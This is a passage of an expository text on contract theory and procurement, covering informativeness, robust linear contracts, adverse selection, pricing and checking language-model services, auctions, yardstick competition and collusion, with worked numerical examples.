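A more practical way to reduce both costs is to collect better evidence. Suppose the publisher asks the customer whether the first salesman, who has no money and doesn't mind risk, knew the catalogue. Her answer is useful to the publisher only as evidence of whether he prepared. She says yes 90% of the time if he did and 30% of the time if he didn't, regardless of whether she buys anything. The publisher now pays a bonus only if the salesman makes the sale *and* the customer says yes. The chance of both is 0.72 with preparation and 0.12 without, so the bonus needs to be only 2/0.6, or $3.33. The salesman's expected pay falls from $4 to $2.40, and his rent falls from $2 to 40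 cents.

Bengt Holmström turned this into a general principle in 1979, now often called the *informativeness principle*. Pay should depend on every available signal that adds to what the principal can already infer about effort, and on nothing else, because basing pay on a signal that adds nothing would only expose the agent to more risk. Stole gives the exact condition. Let f(x, s, a) be the probability of result x and signal s when the agent takes action a. The principal can ignore s if f(x, s, a) = y(x, a) × z(x, s), because once she knows x, the probability of each signal no longer depends on the agent's action.

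He applies the principle to insurance. Suppose careful driving makes an accident less likely but doesn't affect how much damage an accident does. The insurer then can't infer anything about the driver's care from the size of the loss, so the driver's share of the bill shouldn't depend on that size. The best policy covers the whole loss apart from a fixed deductible.

The principle also implies that pay should sometimes fall as results improve, because a better result is not always better evidence of effort. In another of Stole's examples, a hard-working agent produces a low, middling or high result with chances of 40%, 10% and 50%, and an idle one with chances of 50%, 40% and 10%. A middling result is four times as likely from the idle agent, while a low result is only 1.25 times as likely. The best contract therefore pays least for the middling result. An agent who can throw away part of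 his output would then turn middling results into low ones to earn more.

Dütting and colleagues give an example with six possible results, worth between 1 and 5.2 to the principal. The optimal contract pays the agent about 3.93 for a result of 5, 2.04 for a result of 5.1, and nothing for 5.2. A salesman paid this way would hide or cancel orders. The principal would also have to know the probability of every result under every action. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) warn in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* that small errors in these probabilities can change the optimal contract.

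### The case for paying a fixed share

Real incentive schemes are usually much simpler. A common one is the linear contract, which gives the agent a fixed fraction of the principal's return, as a sales commission does. The publisher's $5 bonus is linear, because it is 25% of the $20 return from a sale, and a failure returns nothing and earns no bonus. When more than two results are possible, the optimal contract is rarely linear, so theorists have looked for other reasons why linear contracts are popular.

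Holmström and Paul Milgrom offered an early explanation for linear contracts in 1987. In their model, the agent adjusts his effort as he goes along. A bonus for the hundredth sale of the year motivates a salesman who has made 99 sales to work in December, but not one who has made only 40. A fixed commission per sale gives both the same reward for their next sale. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, argues that their result depends on a special assumption about risk, which makes the best incentives the same at every moment, whatever has happened so far.

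His own explanation assumes that the principal knows only some of the actions the agent could take. The agent may have other options that have never occurred to her. She can't assign probabilities to them, so she judges each contract by the lowest average profit it could give her.

Suppose she knows that a consultant has a method that raises $1,800 on average and costs him $200. She offers him a third of whatever he raises.

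1. With the method she knows about, he would receive $600 and clear $400. Whatever else he can do, he will pick something that leaves him at least as well off.
2. No action has a negative cost, so if he clears at least $400 on average, his pay must average at least $400.
3. She keeps $2 for every dollar he receives, so she makes at least $800 on average.

This guarantee is exact, because he might know a way to raise slightly more than $1,200 at no cost to himself. He would prefer it to the action she knows about, and she would make about $800 instead of the $1,200 she hoped for. A 20% share would guarantee her only $640, and a 50% share would guarantee $700. Carroll shows that the best share is the square root of the ratio of the known action's cost to its average output, which here is √(200/1,800), or one third. If she knows of several actions, she does this calculation for each and picks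 the share with the highest guarantee.

The remaining step is to show that no other contract guarantees her more. Suppose, for example, that the method she knows about always raises at least $1,500, and she pays the consultant a $600 bonus if he raises that much and nothing otherwise. He again clears $400 with that method. But he might also know a costless gamble that raises exactly $1,500 slightly more than two times in three and nothing otherwise. He would take the gamble, and she would make only about $600 on average.

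She could instead pay him a 40% share of the result. On a graph of his pay against the result, this contract is a straight line from zero through the point where he first earns the $600 bonus. It never pays him less than the bonus did, and he now clears $520 with the method she knows about. She keeps $1.50 for each dollar he receives, so her guarantee rises from $600 to $780. Cutting his share to a third raises her guarantee to $800.

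Carroll's proof does the same for any contract. He finds the combination of average result and average pay that is worst for the principal, then draws a straight line through that point that never falls below the contract's graph. He shows that paying according to this line guarantees her at least as much as the original contract. In the bonus example, the point is an average result of $1,000 with average pay of $400. It lies on the line but not on the bonus's graph, because the gamble mixes two results. The principal can drop any fixed payment included in the line, because it doesn't affect the agent's choice.

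A linear contract is still best if the principal knows a minimum cost for producing any given average output, if the agent insists on a minimum average profit, or if the principal fears only one hidden option rather than an unlimited number. The argument requires limited liability. Without it, the principal could sell the consultant the project for $1,600 and guarantee herself that amount. The argument also fails if the agent might be able to steal the output, because then no contract guarantees the principal anything.

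Dütting and colleagues also find that a linear contract gives the principal the best guarantee, under a different kind of uncertainty. Their principal knows every action the agent could take, what each costs him and what it yields on average, but not how the results vary around that average.

### What the caution costs

A principal who prepares for the worst case gives up some profit if it doesn't happen. If the consultant's only alternative to the $1,800 method is to do nothing, a share of one ninth is enough to make him use it, and she keeps $1,600. By offering a third instead, she gives up $400 to protect herself against other methods he may not have.

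In the salesman's case, the publisher knows that an unprepared visit makes a sale 40% of the time, at no cost to him. If she pays the 25% commission, she expects $12 but is guaranteed only $6, because he might have some effortless trick that works slightly more often than an unprepared visit. If she pays almost no commission, she is guaranteed almost $8, since he will do at least as well as he would unprepared. Under Carroll's criterion, she should therefore give up on getting him to prepare. For the criterion to favor a commission large enough to make him prepare, a sale would have to be worth more than about $29. If she trusts her list of his options, the threshold is $10. A publisher with even a rough idea of how common such tricks are would do better to use that estimate than to follow the criterion.

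Carroll suggests that people who write contracts can't write down their problem in full, so they settle for terms that work reasonably well across a range of rough models rather than strictly maximising the worst case. He also warns theorists against citing his result when they assume linear contracts for convenience in models where the principal knows all the agent's options, because the best share is then generally different. Even by the worst-case standard, the principal can do better by choosing the share at random, since the hidden option that does most damage under one share does less under another. Carroll raised this possibility but left open the form of the best lottery.

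### How far a fixed share can fall short

If the principal does know all the agent's options, we can calculate how much she loses by using a linear contract. In Dütting and colleagues' simplest example, the agent produces a result worth $1 if he idles and $3 if he works, and working costs him $1.33. She could pay him $1.33 only for the better result and keep $1.67. Under a linear contract, she has to offer him two thirds of the result's value to make him work, which leaves her $1. The linear contract costs her more because it also pays him a share of the first dollar, which he would have produced anyway.

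They prove that with n possible actions, the best linear contract always earns the principal at least 1/n of what the optimal contract does, and that this bound is tight. The worst cases resemble this three-action example.

| Average result | Cost to the agent | Result less cost | Share needed | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0 | $1.00 | 0% | $1 |
| $10 | $8.10 | $1.90 | 90% | $1 |
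| $100 | $97.20 | $2.80 | 99% | $1 |

Each harder action produces ten times as much as the one before, but the agent's added cost is nearly as large as the increase, so the agent must receive almost all of the increase to choose it. The principal keeps $1 whichever action she pays for. If each action always produces its average result, she could instead pay $97.20 for a result of $100 and nothing for anything less, and keep $2.80. As the multiple rises above ten, the amount she keeps approaches $3, and the gap between this amount and $1 grows with the number of actions.

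The loss is much smaller in less extreme cases. It grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest average results, and likewise for costs. A linear contract therefore does very badly only if the agent has many options that differ enormously in both results and costs. Dütting and colleagues say that few, if any, of the popular models have all three features. In their survey's running example, which has three actions and results worth 0, 1 or 7, the best linear contract earns the principal 3 and the optimal contract earns 3.5.

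A less drastic simplification requires only that pay never fall as the result improves. This would at least stop the salesman from cancelling orders. But in the worst case it loses a factor of n − 1, nearly as much as the factor of n lost with a linear contract.

### When the cost of effort is private too

Suppose preparing costs half of all salesmen $2 and the other half $4, and each salesman alone knows his own cost. A $5 bonus gets only the low-cost salesmen to prepare and earns the publisher $9 on average. A $10 bonus gets both kinds to prepare but earns her only $8, no more than she would make by paying nothing.

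The publisher would save nothing by offering high-cost salesmen a cheaper alternative to the $5 bonus, even though a menu of contracts helped the buyer in the last section, who faced an agent with private costs. A high-cost salesman can always take the $5 offer, not prepare, and still earn $2 on average, so any alternative has to be worth at least $2 to him. The city in the repair example did better because luck played no part in its results, so a manager who picked the wrong contract still had to achieve the final cost he was paid for.

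Gottlieb and Moreira (2011) study this interaction in *Simultaneous Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, where each agent privately knows his chances of success with and without effort. A long menu of contracts gives agents many ways to pose as someone less able and then slack off, and the principal has to pay rents to deter all of them, so she often does better with a short menu. Agents with poor chances all get the same flat payment and no rent. Three contracts are enough, even with infinitely many kinds of agent, if effort adds no more than twice its cost and the differences between agents meet certain conditions. When Gottlieb and Moreira apply the model to a regulated firm, the menu can shrink to a fixed-price contract and a cost-plus contract, the pair that Rogerson had studied.

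A single linear contract can be too simple for this problem, though. *Bayesian Agency* (2021) shows that the contract's worst-case shortfall grows at least in proportion to the number of kinds of agent, even if each agent has only two possible actions.

Sometimes the principal must offer everyone the same terms. Alonso Alvarez, Ekren and Huang (2026), in *Principal-agent problems with adverse selection*, model a project that runs over time under a single contract, with an agent whose cost of effort is either low or high. Because he has no menu of contracts to choose from, he doesn't reveal his cost at the outset, and the principal can only infer it gradually from the output.

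The two kinds of agent must receive the same final payment if they produce the same record, so the principal can't promise one of them a great deal and the other very little. The difference between what the two can expect must always stay within limits, which the three mathematicians calculate. The best contract then depends on the output so far, what each kind of agent can still expect, and the principal's current belief about which kind she has hired.

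If each kind of agent must be willing to sign after learning his cost, a menu of contracts is at least as good for the principal as a single contract, because she could put the same contract on the menu twice. But an agent who signs before learning his cost is easier to satisfy, as with the landlord's flat $700. A single contract signed before he learns his cost can therefore earn her more than a menu offered afterward, as it did in the paper's numerical examples.

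### Paying for language-model services

Contract theorists have recently applied these ideas to companies that use large language models to answer questions or write code for clients. The client is the principal and the company is the agent. The company chooses which model to run and how many *tokens* (pieces of text about a word long or shorter) to let it produce. The client sees only the finished answer.

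Providers usually charge by the token. Suppose a provider charges 2 cents per thousand tokens, which cost 1 cent to produce with a good model and half a cent with a weak one. The provider earns more per token with the weak model, and earns still more if the answers are needlessly long. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, list the temptations as needless length, overthinking easy problems and secretly using cheaper models. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, cite research that found clients have trouble detecting a swapped model from its answers alone.

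The contract in these papers is meant to influence the provider, who bears the costs and keeps the profits. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, instead tested the effect of adding incentive language to the model's prompt. Across 240 runs of two models on 60 tasks, it had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). A policy that gave the models more computing resources where needed raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost.

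Sreenivas and Larson's client pays the provider a share α of the value of correct answers. Accuracy rises with the number of tokens x, quickly at first and then more slowly, towards a ceiling M that differs between models:

accuracy = M(1 − e^(−kx))

Here k measures how quickly the model approaches its ceiling. If a token costs the provider c, and we measure c in units of what one percentage point of accuracy is worth to the client, he keeps adding tokens until the last one earns him just what it costs. This gives

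x = (1/k) ln(α/τ), where τ = c/(Mk)

An agent whose share is below τ produces nothing. Many models also use some tokens before they produce any correct answers, which adds a fixed cost.

The provider compares his best profit with each model. Usually the cheaper model is more profitable at low shares and the better one at high shares, so he switches at a single share. For example, he might choose between two small Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, to solve a set of mathematics problems. For every $1 that a percentage point of accuracy is worth to the client, Sreenivas and Larson assume that a token costs half a cent with the smaller model and 2 cents with the larger. The provider then switches to the larger model at a share of about 37%.

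Under their fitted curves, quality jumps at the share where he switches models. Just below that share, he uses about 695 tokens on the smaller model and gets 47% of the answers right, and the client keeps roughly $30. Just above it, he uses about 590 tokens on the larger model and gets about 70% right, and she keeps roughly $45. If she settled for the smaller model, she would do best to offer him about 14%, which would leave her $37. Her best contract therefore offers him just enough to make him switch.

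Sreenivas and Larson tested whether a provider could find the best response without knowing the curves. They let a learning algorithm choose models and token budgets over 2,000 rounds of 16 questions each. The table shows the shares at which the algorithm switched within three families of models. MATH is a set of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro is a set of questions from many disciplines.

| Questions | Cheaper and dearer model | Predicted switch | Learned switch |
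|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Llama 1B and 3B | 0.367 | 0.409 |
| MATH | DeepSeek 1.5B and 7B | 0.731 | 0.817 |
| MATH | Gemma E2B and E4B | 0.255 | 0.286 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama 1B and 3B | 0.589 | 0.633 |
| MMLU-Pro | DeepSeek 1.5B and 7B | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma E2B and E4B | 0.339 | 0.286 |

For some pairs of models, the algorithm's preference never switched. On MATH, it always preferred the smallest Llama model to a DeepSeek model that could reach much higher accuracy, because the DeepSeek model used nearly 1,000 tokens before it got anything right. It also always preferred a Gemma model to the same DeepSeek model, even though Gemma cost more per token, because Gemma needed fewer tokens. Both results matched the theory's predictions. A second algorithm, which played the client against the trained provider for 3,000 rounds, also settled close to the predicted best share. A stronger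 language model, used as the provider instead, mostly chose the right model but not the right number of tokens.

These tests show that simple algorithms can find the predicted answer. They are weaker evidence about the market, because Sreenivas and Larson chose the more expensive model's price for most pairs so that a switch would occur, and no commercial provider took part.

### Checking the work only when it helps

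Sreenivas and Larson assume that the client can check for free whether an answer is right. In practice, quick checks are often unreliable and good ones are often expensive. Saig and colleagues therefore study contracts that start with a cheap check and specify in advance which results will lead to an expensive one. The provider's pay depends on the results of both checks.

The cost of checking can eliminate the client's gain. Suppose a good model costs the provider $1 to run and produces an answer worth $2, while a bad one costs nothing and produces a worthless answer. If the client can tell them apart only with a $1 inspection, she must pay $1 for the inspection and $1 to the provider, which leaves her with nothing. In the ordinary problem without inspection costs, she can always secure some gain with a linear contract.

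In their first experiment, Saig and colleagues used 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a public test of how well models follow instructions, and three older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o. The cheap check was whether the answer was longer than 250 characters. The costly check was a human comparison with an answer by GPT-4 Turbo. They assumed that a winning answer was worth $2 to the client.

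The best contract sends only short answers to the human judge. It pays 47 cents for a short answer that wins and 3 cents for any long answer. Length helps indicate which model the provider used, because GPT-4o Mini, the cheapest of the three models, tends to write longer answers than GPT-4o. Under this contract, the provider chooses GPT-4o and the client gains $1.00 per answer on average, 14% more than under the best contract without a conditional second check.

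The second experiment used the results of six OpenAI models, up to GPT-5, on SWE-Bench, a benchmark in which models try to fix real software faults. The client ran two tests and could then pay for eight more. When tests were cheap, the client ordered the extra tests under the best contract after a perfect score on the first two. When tests cost more, the client ordered them only after a complete failure, and when they were expensive enough, never. Among the combinations that Saig and colleagues compared, 3 initial tests followed by up to 17 more worked best.

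Contracts like these can be hard to compute. If there are many models and the two checks are related in complicated ways, no efficient method can guarantee a contract within any fixed factor of the best one unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. If the two checks are independent, as when each runs on a different random sample of faults, an efficient method finds the cheapest contract that makes the provider use the most expensive model. That contract needs to pay him for only one combination of results.

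The client might also save money by inspecting at random. Suppose she inspects one answer in ten instead of every answer and pays ten times as much when an inspection goes well. The provider's average pay is the same, but the client spends a tenth as much on inspections. She can always do slightly better by inspecting less often and raising the reward in proportion, so no contract is best. This scheme replaces Mirrlees's rare penalty with a rare reward and is just as impractical.

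Saig and colleagues describe two realistic restrictions, and a best contract exists again under either one. The client may be unable to commit to how often she will inspect, so she inspects only when it is worthwhile at that moment. Or the contract may let an inspection lower the provider's pay but never raise it, which suits software, where inspections mostly find bugs.

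## Making contractors compete for a task

The buyer, to whom the job is worth $100, gained $25 on average when only one contractor could do it. Suppose a second contractor is available. His cost is also equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and it is independent of the first contractor's.

She can now hold a *second-price auction*. Both contractors submit sealed bids, the lower bidder gets the job, and she pays him the amount of the other bid. A contractor can do no better than bid his true cost, because his bid affects whether he wins but not what he is paid if he wins. Suppose his cost is $30. If he bids $40, the result changes only when the other bid is between $30 and $40, and then he loses a job that would have paid more than his cost. If he bids $20, the only extra jobs he wins pay less than $30.

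The buyer therefore pays the higher of the two costs, which averages $66.67, and gains $33.33. With N contractors, the second-lowest cost averages 200/(N + 1), so her average gain is

100(N − 1)/(N + 1)

She can do better by also refusing to pay more than $50, the best price to offer a single contractor. With two contractors, both costs are below $50 a quarter of the time, and the cap makes no difference. Half the time only one cost is below $50, and she pays $50 instead of an average of $75. In the remaining quarter both are above $50 and she hires nobody, so she loses the $16.67 she would have gained on average. The cap raises her average gain from $33.33 to $41.67. The best cap is $50 however many contractors bid, since each one's virtual cost is still twice his actual cost.

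| Contractors | Gain without a cap | Gain with a $50 cap | What the cap adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $25.00 | $25.00 |
| 2 | $33.33 | $41.67 | $8.33 |
| 3 | $50.00 | $53.13 | $3.13 |
| 4 | $60.00 | $61.25 | $1.25 |

A lone contractor who faces no cap can ask for the full $100, which is why the first entry is zero.

Public buyers more often use a *first-price auction*, in which the winner is paid his own bid. Contractors then bid above their costs. With two contractors and a $100 limit on bids, each bids halfway between his cost and $100, and the average price is again $66.67. Roger Myerson proved a general version of this result in 1981. The buyer pays the same on average under any two procedures that always choose the same winner, provided that costs are independent, nobody minds risk, and a contractor with the highest possible cost expects no profit from either procedure.

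### One more bidder or a better price

In the table, the buyer does better with two contractors and no cap than with one contractor and the best cap, and better with three and no cap than with two and the best cap. Bulow and Klemperer (1996) proved in *Auctions Versus Negotiations* that this holds generally. They wrote about selling a company to the highest bidder, but the same argument applies to a buyer.

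On average, the buyer gains the net value of whoever does the job, which is $100 minus that contractor's virtual cost. With one contractor and the best cap, she gets his net value or zero, whichever is larger, because she can decline to hire him. With two contractors and no cap, she gets the larger of their two net values. The second contractor's net value replaces the guaranteed zero. It can be anything from −$100 to $100 and averages zero, but she gets it only when it is larger than the first contractor's. On average, she can't lose from this change, and she usually gains. The same reasoning applies if she starts with any number of contractors.

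The extra bidder must be serious, meaning that his cost is no more than the job is worth. If he only might be serious, he adds proportionately less. In the example, a second contractor is worth more than the cap only if he is at least 75% likely to be serious. The proof also assumes that the bidders are alike and that virtual cost rises with actual cost. A buyer with several identical jobs, each going to a different contractor, needs one extra bidder per job.

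Bulow and Klemperer conclude that sellers should usually focus on finding bidders rather than working out the best terms. Setting the best cap requires knowing the cost distribution and having the resolve to turn down a profitable deal, while a simple auction requires neither. They apply the result to the 1993 sale of Paramount, which had agreed to a takeover by Viacom on terms that discouraged rivals, including a $100 million fee if anyone else bought the company. The two boards argued that shutting out other bidders had secured a higher price than an open auction would have. QVC, a rival bidder, challenged the deal, and the Delaware courts ruled in its favor, a decision Bulow and Klemperer support.

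Their comparison takes the number of bidders as given, but preparing a bid costs money. In *Why Do Sellers (Usually) Prefer Auctions?*, Bulow and Klemperer (2009) compare an ordinary auction with a process in which possible bidders decide one after another whether to enter. The sequential process is always more efficient, but an early bidder can make an offer that deters later ones, which reduces the seller's revenue. The auction attracts more entrants and usually raises more money.

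Finding bidders can also be expensive for the buyer. In the example with a $50 cap, the second contractor adds $16.67 to her gain, the third $11.46 and the fourth $8.13. If each bid costs her $10 to solicit and process, she should stop at three. Without the cap, the third contractor would add $16.67 and the fourth $10, so a buyer who sets such a cap has less reason to look for more bidders.

Government contracts typically attract few bids, and officials often let only one firm bid. In *Winning by Default*, Kang and Miller estimated a model in which the official first decides whether to solicit bids and how hard to look for more, then negotiates with the firms that bid. In their estimates, the cost of soliciting, identifying and processing another bid is large relative to what the extra competition saves. This would explain why there is so little competition even if officials are neither corrupt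 nor lazy.

Excluding some firms can bring in more bidders. Governments often reserve part of their budgets for small businesses. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden, 2026) cites an empirical study which found that without these reserved contracts, small firms' participation would fall by 40%, and procurement costs would rise significantly as a result.

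### Auctioning an incentive contract

A contractor who wins an auction may still need an incentive to keep his costs down. Suppose the city in the repair example, which offered one firm a menu of cost-sharing contracts, can now choose between two such firms.

Laffont and Tirole (1987), in *Auctioning Incentive Contracts*, found that the best auction uses the two lowest bids and gives the winner a linear incentive contract. In the repair example, the city can achieve this by auctioning the right to choose from the single-firm menu. A firm with a starting cost of $600 would make $50 from the menu, and one with a starting cost of $650 would make $12.50, so they bid those amounts. The first firm wins, pays the second firm's bid of $12.50, and picks the flat $600, which leaves it with $587.50 after the payment. Competition cuts its profit to $37.50, but it still saves the full $100, as it would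 have without a rival.

The next table compares this auction with a simpler one in which firms bid for an ordinary fixed-price contract.

| Firms | City pays, fixed price | City pays, best menu | What the menu saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $650.00 | $633.33 | $16.67 |
| 2 | $616.67 | $608.33 | $8.33 |
| 3 | $600.00 | $595.00 | $5.00 |

Adding a second firm to the fixed-price auction saves the city $33.33, twice as much as designing the best menu for one firm. The menu also matters less as more firms bid, because the winner tends to be an efficient firm, and efficient firms choose contracts close to a fixed price. McAfee and McMillan (1987) reached a similar result in *Competition for Agency Contracts*, where a more able agent keeps a larger share of what his extra work produces.

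If every bidder must accept the same sharing rate, the buyer can no longer treat choosing the firm and motivating it as separate problems. In *Bidding for Contracts*, McAfee and McMillan (1986) study a government that takes sealed bids and reimburses a set fraction of the winner's cost. Suppose one firm expects the work to cost $600 and its nearest rival expects $640. Under a fixed price, the cheaper firm can win with a bid just under $640 and make about $40. If the government reimburses half of all costs, the firm's cost advantage falls to $20, and so does its profit. Reimbursement also protects a firm that dislikes risk, but it gives the firm less reason to save. Under full reimbursement, the government could no longer tell from the bids which firm was cheapest. They found that the best contract usually reimburses part of the cost, though a fixed price is sometimes optimal and full reimbursement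 never is.

### When competition raises the bill

A firm in the repair example has to deliver the final cost it promised. But if luck affects the result, a firm can bid low to win, then slack off and blame bad luck. Chakraborty, Khalil and Lawarree (2020) show in *Competitive Procurement with Ex Post Moral Hazard* that competition can hurt the buyer in that case.

In the publisher's case, preparing for a visit raises a salesman's chance of a sale from 40% to 80%. Suppose preparing costs half of all salesmen the equivalent of $2 in effort and the other half $2.40, and only the salesman himself knows his cost. If the publisher has just one salesman, a $6 bonus per sale gets him to prepare whatever his cost, and she pays an average of $4.80 per visit.

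Now suppose that two salesmen apply and she has to hire a low-cost one if there is one. A high-cost salesman who tells the truth has a 25% chance of getting the job. If he claims a low cost, his chance rises to 75%, and once hired he can skip the preparation and still earn the bonus 40% of the time. To keep him honest, she must offer him an $11 bonus if she hires him as a high-cost salesman. The bonus for low-cost salesmen falls to $5.33, but the average amount she pays rises to $5.40. She would do better to pick one of the two at random and offer him a $6 bonus.

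Chakraborty and colleagues find that competition hurts when contractors' costs are nearly alike and slacking is a serious problem. In other cases it helps up to a certain number of bidders, or without limit. A buyer who faces too much competition can restrict the number of bidders or sometimes award the job to a less efficient bidder. They note that the European Commission recommends inviting only some suppliers when many are available, and that California's transport department passed over the lowest bidder in nearly 4% of its auctions. These practices fit the theory but don't confirm it, since officials also reject low bids for other reasons, such as missing paperwork.

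### Comparing firms that face the same costs

Some firms, such as water suppliers in different towns, can't compete for each other's customers because it would be wasteful to build a second set of mains. Harold Demsetz suggested in 1968 that a government could auction the right to be the only supplier, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes. A regulator who oversees several local monopolies can also compare their costs. Chong and Huet (2016) describe this approach, called *yardstick competition*, as suited to local monopolies such as water and public transport.

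Suppose four water companies serve similar towns and start with the same cost. The regulator doesn't know this starting cost, but she sees each company's final cost. As in the repair example, it is efficient for each manager to save $100, which takes $50 worth of effort. The regulator pays each company the average final cost of the other three, plus $50.

A company's own cost doesn't affect what it receives, so it keeps every dollar it saves. If all four companies start at $900, each cuts its cost to $800, receives $850 and just breaks even. If they had started at $700, each would have received $650. The regulator gets the effort that a fixed price would induce and leaves the companies no rent, without having to know their starting cost.

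Shleifer (1985) set out this idea in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* and proved that each firm cuts its costs by the socially efficient amount. He extended the scheme to firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe, such as how hilly their towns are. He also noted that the scheme closely resembles how Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, pays hospitals according to the patient's diagnosis group.

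The regulator can't adjust payments for cost differences it can't observe. If one town has unusually corrosive soil that the regulator doesn't know about, and this adds $30 to costs, the town's company loses $30 through no fault of its own and each of the others gains $10. The regulator must then either let the company fail or rescue it, and companies that expect a rescue have less reason to cut costs.

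The companies might also agree not to cut costs. Each would then have a cost of $900, receive $950 and make $50 without any effort. But a company that broke the agreement would still receive $950 while cutting its cost to $800, and would make $100 after subtracting the cost of its effort. The agreement is therefore unstable if the companies deal with each other only once, but regulated monopolies do so for decades and may be able to sustain it.

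### Taking away the whole rent

Comparing agents can help even when their costs are only loosely related. In the 1980s, Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed that almost any correlation between agents' private information lets the principal reach the first-best outcome and leave the agents no rent.

Suppose two contractors each have a cost of $40 or $60, with equal chances, and their costs match 80% of the time. The buyer asks each for his cost, hires the one who reports the lower cost and pays him that amount, tossing a coin if they tie. By itself, this rule would tempt a $40 contractor to claim $60. There is a 20% chance that the other contractor also reports $60, and the liar would then have a 50% chance of winning the toss and making a $20 profit. His average gain from lying would be $2.

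The buyer can remove this temptation with a side bet. A contractor who reports $60 receives 67 cents if the other also reports $60, and pays $2.67 if the other reports $40. If his cost really is $60, he breaks even on the bet. If it is $40, the other contractor's cost is probably $40 too, so reporting $60 loses him an average of $2 on the bet, which cancels his gain from lying. Both contractors can therefore report honestly, and the buyer gets the job done at the lower of their costs.

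A weaker correlation requires a larger bet. If the costs match 51% of the time, the contractor must stand to win about $120 or lose about $125 on a job worth $100. If they match 50.1% of the time, the stakes are around $1,250. Limited liability rules out such bets, and a contractor who dislikes risk would demand a premium to accept them.

The terms also depend on exact beliefs. At 51%, a contractor whose cost is $60 and who thinks the two costs are unrelated expects to lose $2.45 on the bet and refuses to take part. The contractors can also both report $60 whatever their costs are. Each would then collect the $120, neither would gain by switching to an honest report of $40, and the buyer would pay $300 in all. Glover (2012), in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, judges that such delicate terms and extreme payments make the result a poor explanation of real contracts.

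An ordinary second-price auction does not require exact beliefs, because each contractor does best by bidding its true cost whatever the others do. In research that Glover surveys, something close to this auction is optimal if the principal must set the rules before she knows the particular circumstances and those circumstances vary widely.

When contractors' costs are correlated, a buyer who could take away the whole rent would do better than one who added another bidder. But Bulow and Klemperer find that adding a bidder is still better for the buyer than any standard procedure, in which losers pay nothing, as long as a low cost for one contractor makes low costs for the others more likely.

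According to *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation*, when firms' costs are correlated, a regulator also loses nothing by being unable to commit to long-term contracts, whereas a regulator dealing with a single firm would lose from this.

### Quality the buyer cannot check

An auction favours whoever can do the job most cheaply, and sometimes the cheapest contractor does the worst work. Suppose a contractor's cost is again equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, but his work is worth three times his cost to the buyer. A contractor with a cost of $20 uses thin paint and does work worth $60, while one with a cost of $80 does work worth $240. The buyer can't tell the difference until the paint peels years later.

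In a second-price auction with two contractors, the winner's cost averages $33.33 and his work is worth $100 on average. The principal pays him $66.67 on average, so she gains $33.33. She could instead offer $100 to one contractor chosen at random. He would always accept, his work would be worth $150 on average, and she would gain $50. Adding bidders reduces her average gain from the auction, to $25 with three and $20 with four.

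Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent first analysed this problem in 1995 and showed that the buyer may do best to approach sellers one at a time with take-it-or-leave-it offers. Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Procurement Design*, works out the best procedure for a broad range of relationships between cost and quality. It is usually an auction that allows bids only within certain ranges. A contractor who wants to bid in a gap between ranges must round up to the next permitted bid, and a lottery settles ties. The winner normally receives the second-lowest bid, but in special cases receives less, to stop contractors from dropping to a lower range just to break a tie.

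The simplest version has a single minimum bid. If the minimum is $40, contractors with costs of $10 and $35 both bid $40 and have equal chances, so neither can win by offering cheaper and perhaps shoddier work. This version is optimal if the buyer's gain after allowing for rents rises and then falls as cost increases. If she worries about quality only in some middle range of costs, she should forbid bids in that range and let contractors compete on price above and below it.

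Zhang's solution assumes that the buyer knows how quality varies with cost, which is a strong assumption when she can't see quality. It also leaves out the possibility of rehiring a contractor whose earlier work has lasted.

### Collusion and unlimited bids

Contractors can agree not to compete. Suppose the two contractors in the original $100 example let only the cheaper one bid. If the buyer has set no cap, he can ask for $100 and she gains nothing. If she has set a cap of $50, she still hires him whenever his cost is below that, and gains $37.50 on average. The cap is therefore much more valuable when the contractors collude than when they compete, where it added only $8.33 to her gain.

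Zhang describes work by Yeon-Koo Che, Daniele Condorelli and Jinwoo Kim on contractors who collude without paying each other. To guard against such a cartel, the buyer may have to ignore cost differences within certain ranges, which reduces efficiency somewhat even when nobody colludes.

*At What Cost?* (Palazzotto and Cristi, 2026) shows that a first-price auction without a cap doesn't guarantee that an efficient supplier will win, even if the suppliers don't collude. Suppose two suppliers have costs of $100 and $200 and the buyer will accept any price. In one equilibrium, neither supplier ever bids below $1,000. Each chooses a random bid of $1,000 or more, with probabilities that make all such bids equally profitable on average for the other. For the lower-cost supplier, a bid of $1,900 wins half as often as a bid of $1,000 but earns twice as much profit when it wins.

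At prices this high, the $100 difference in costs barely affects who wins. The cheaper supplier wins only about 52% of the time, so the average cost of doing the work is $148 instead of $100. If the lowest bid is higher still, the cheaper supplier's chance of winning approaches 50%. Adding many high-cost suppliers makes the outcome worse, and adding low-cost ones doesn't remove the problem. These equilibria show a risk of auctions without a price cap, but they aren't a forecast, because they require a buyer who will pay any price and suppliers who settle on enormous bids.

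If the highest possible cost is 100 times the lowest, the work can cost up to 100 times as much as it should in an auction without a cap on bids. Limiting bids to the range of possible costs reduces this worst case to about 14 times. A buyer who has a fallback supplier at the highest cost can reduce it to about 4 times by capping bids at roughly 27 times the lowest cost. Keeping the cap secret or choosing it at random can't improve much on this if she knows only the range of costs.

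Many buyers already set a maximum price. European rules let authorities reject any bid above a budget they set in advance. Japan's national government keeps the maximum price for its construction contracts secret and asks for new bids if nobody bids below it.

### Splitting the work

A buyer who always gives the whole job to the cheapest supplier may drive the others out of business. She could then face monopoly prices, and she would have no replacement if that supplier failed. Garimidi and colleagues study ways to divide the work, mainly for blockchains, which are shared ledgers maintained by many independent computers. A blockchain becomes unsafe if one operator does most of the work.

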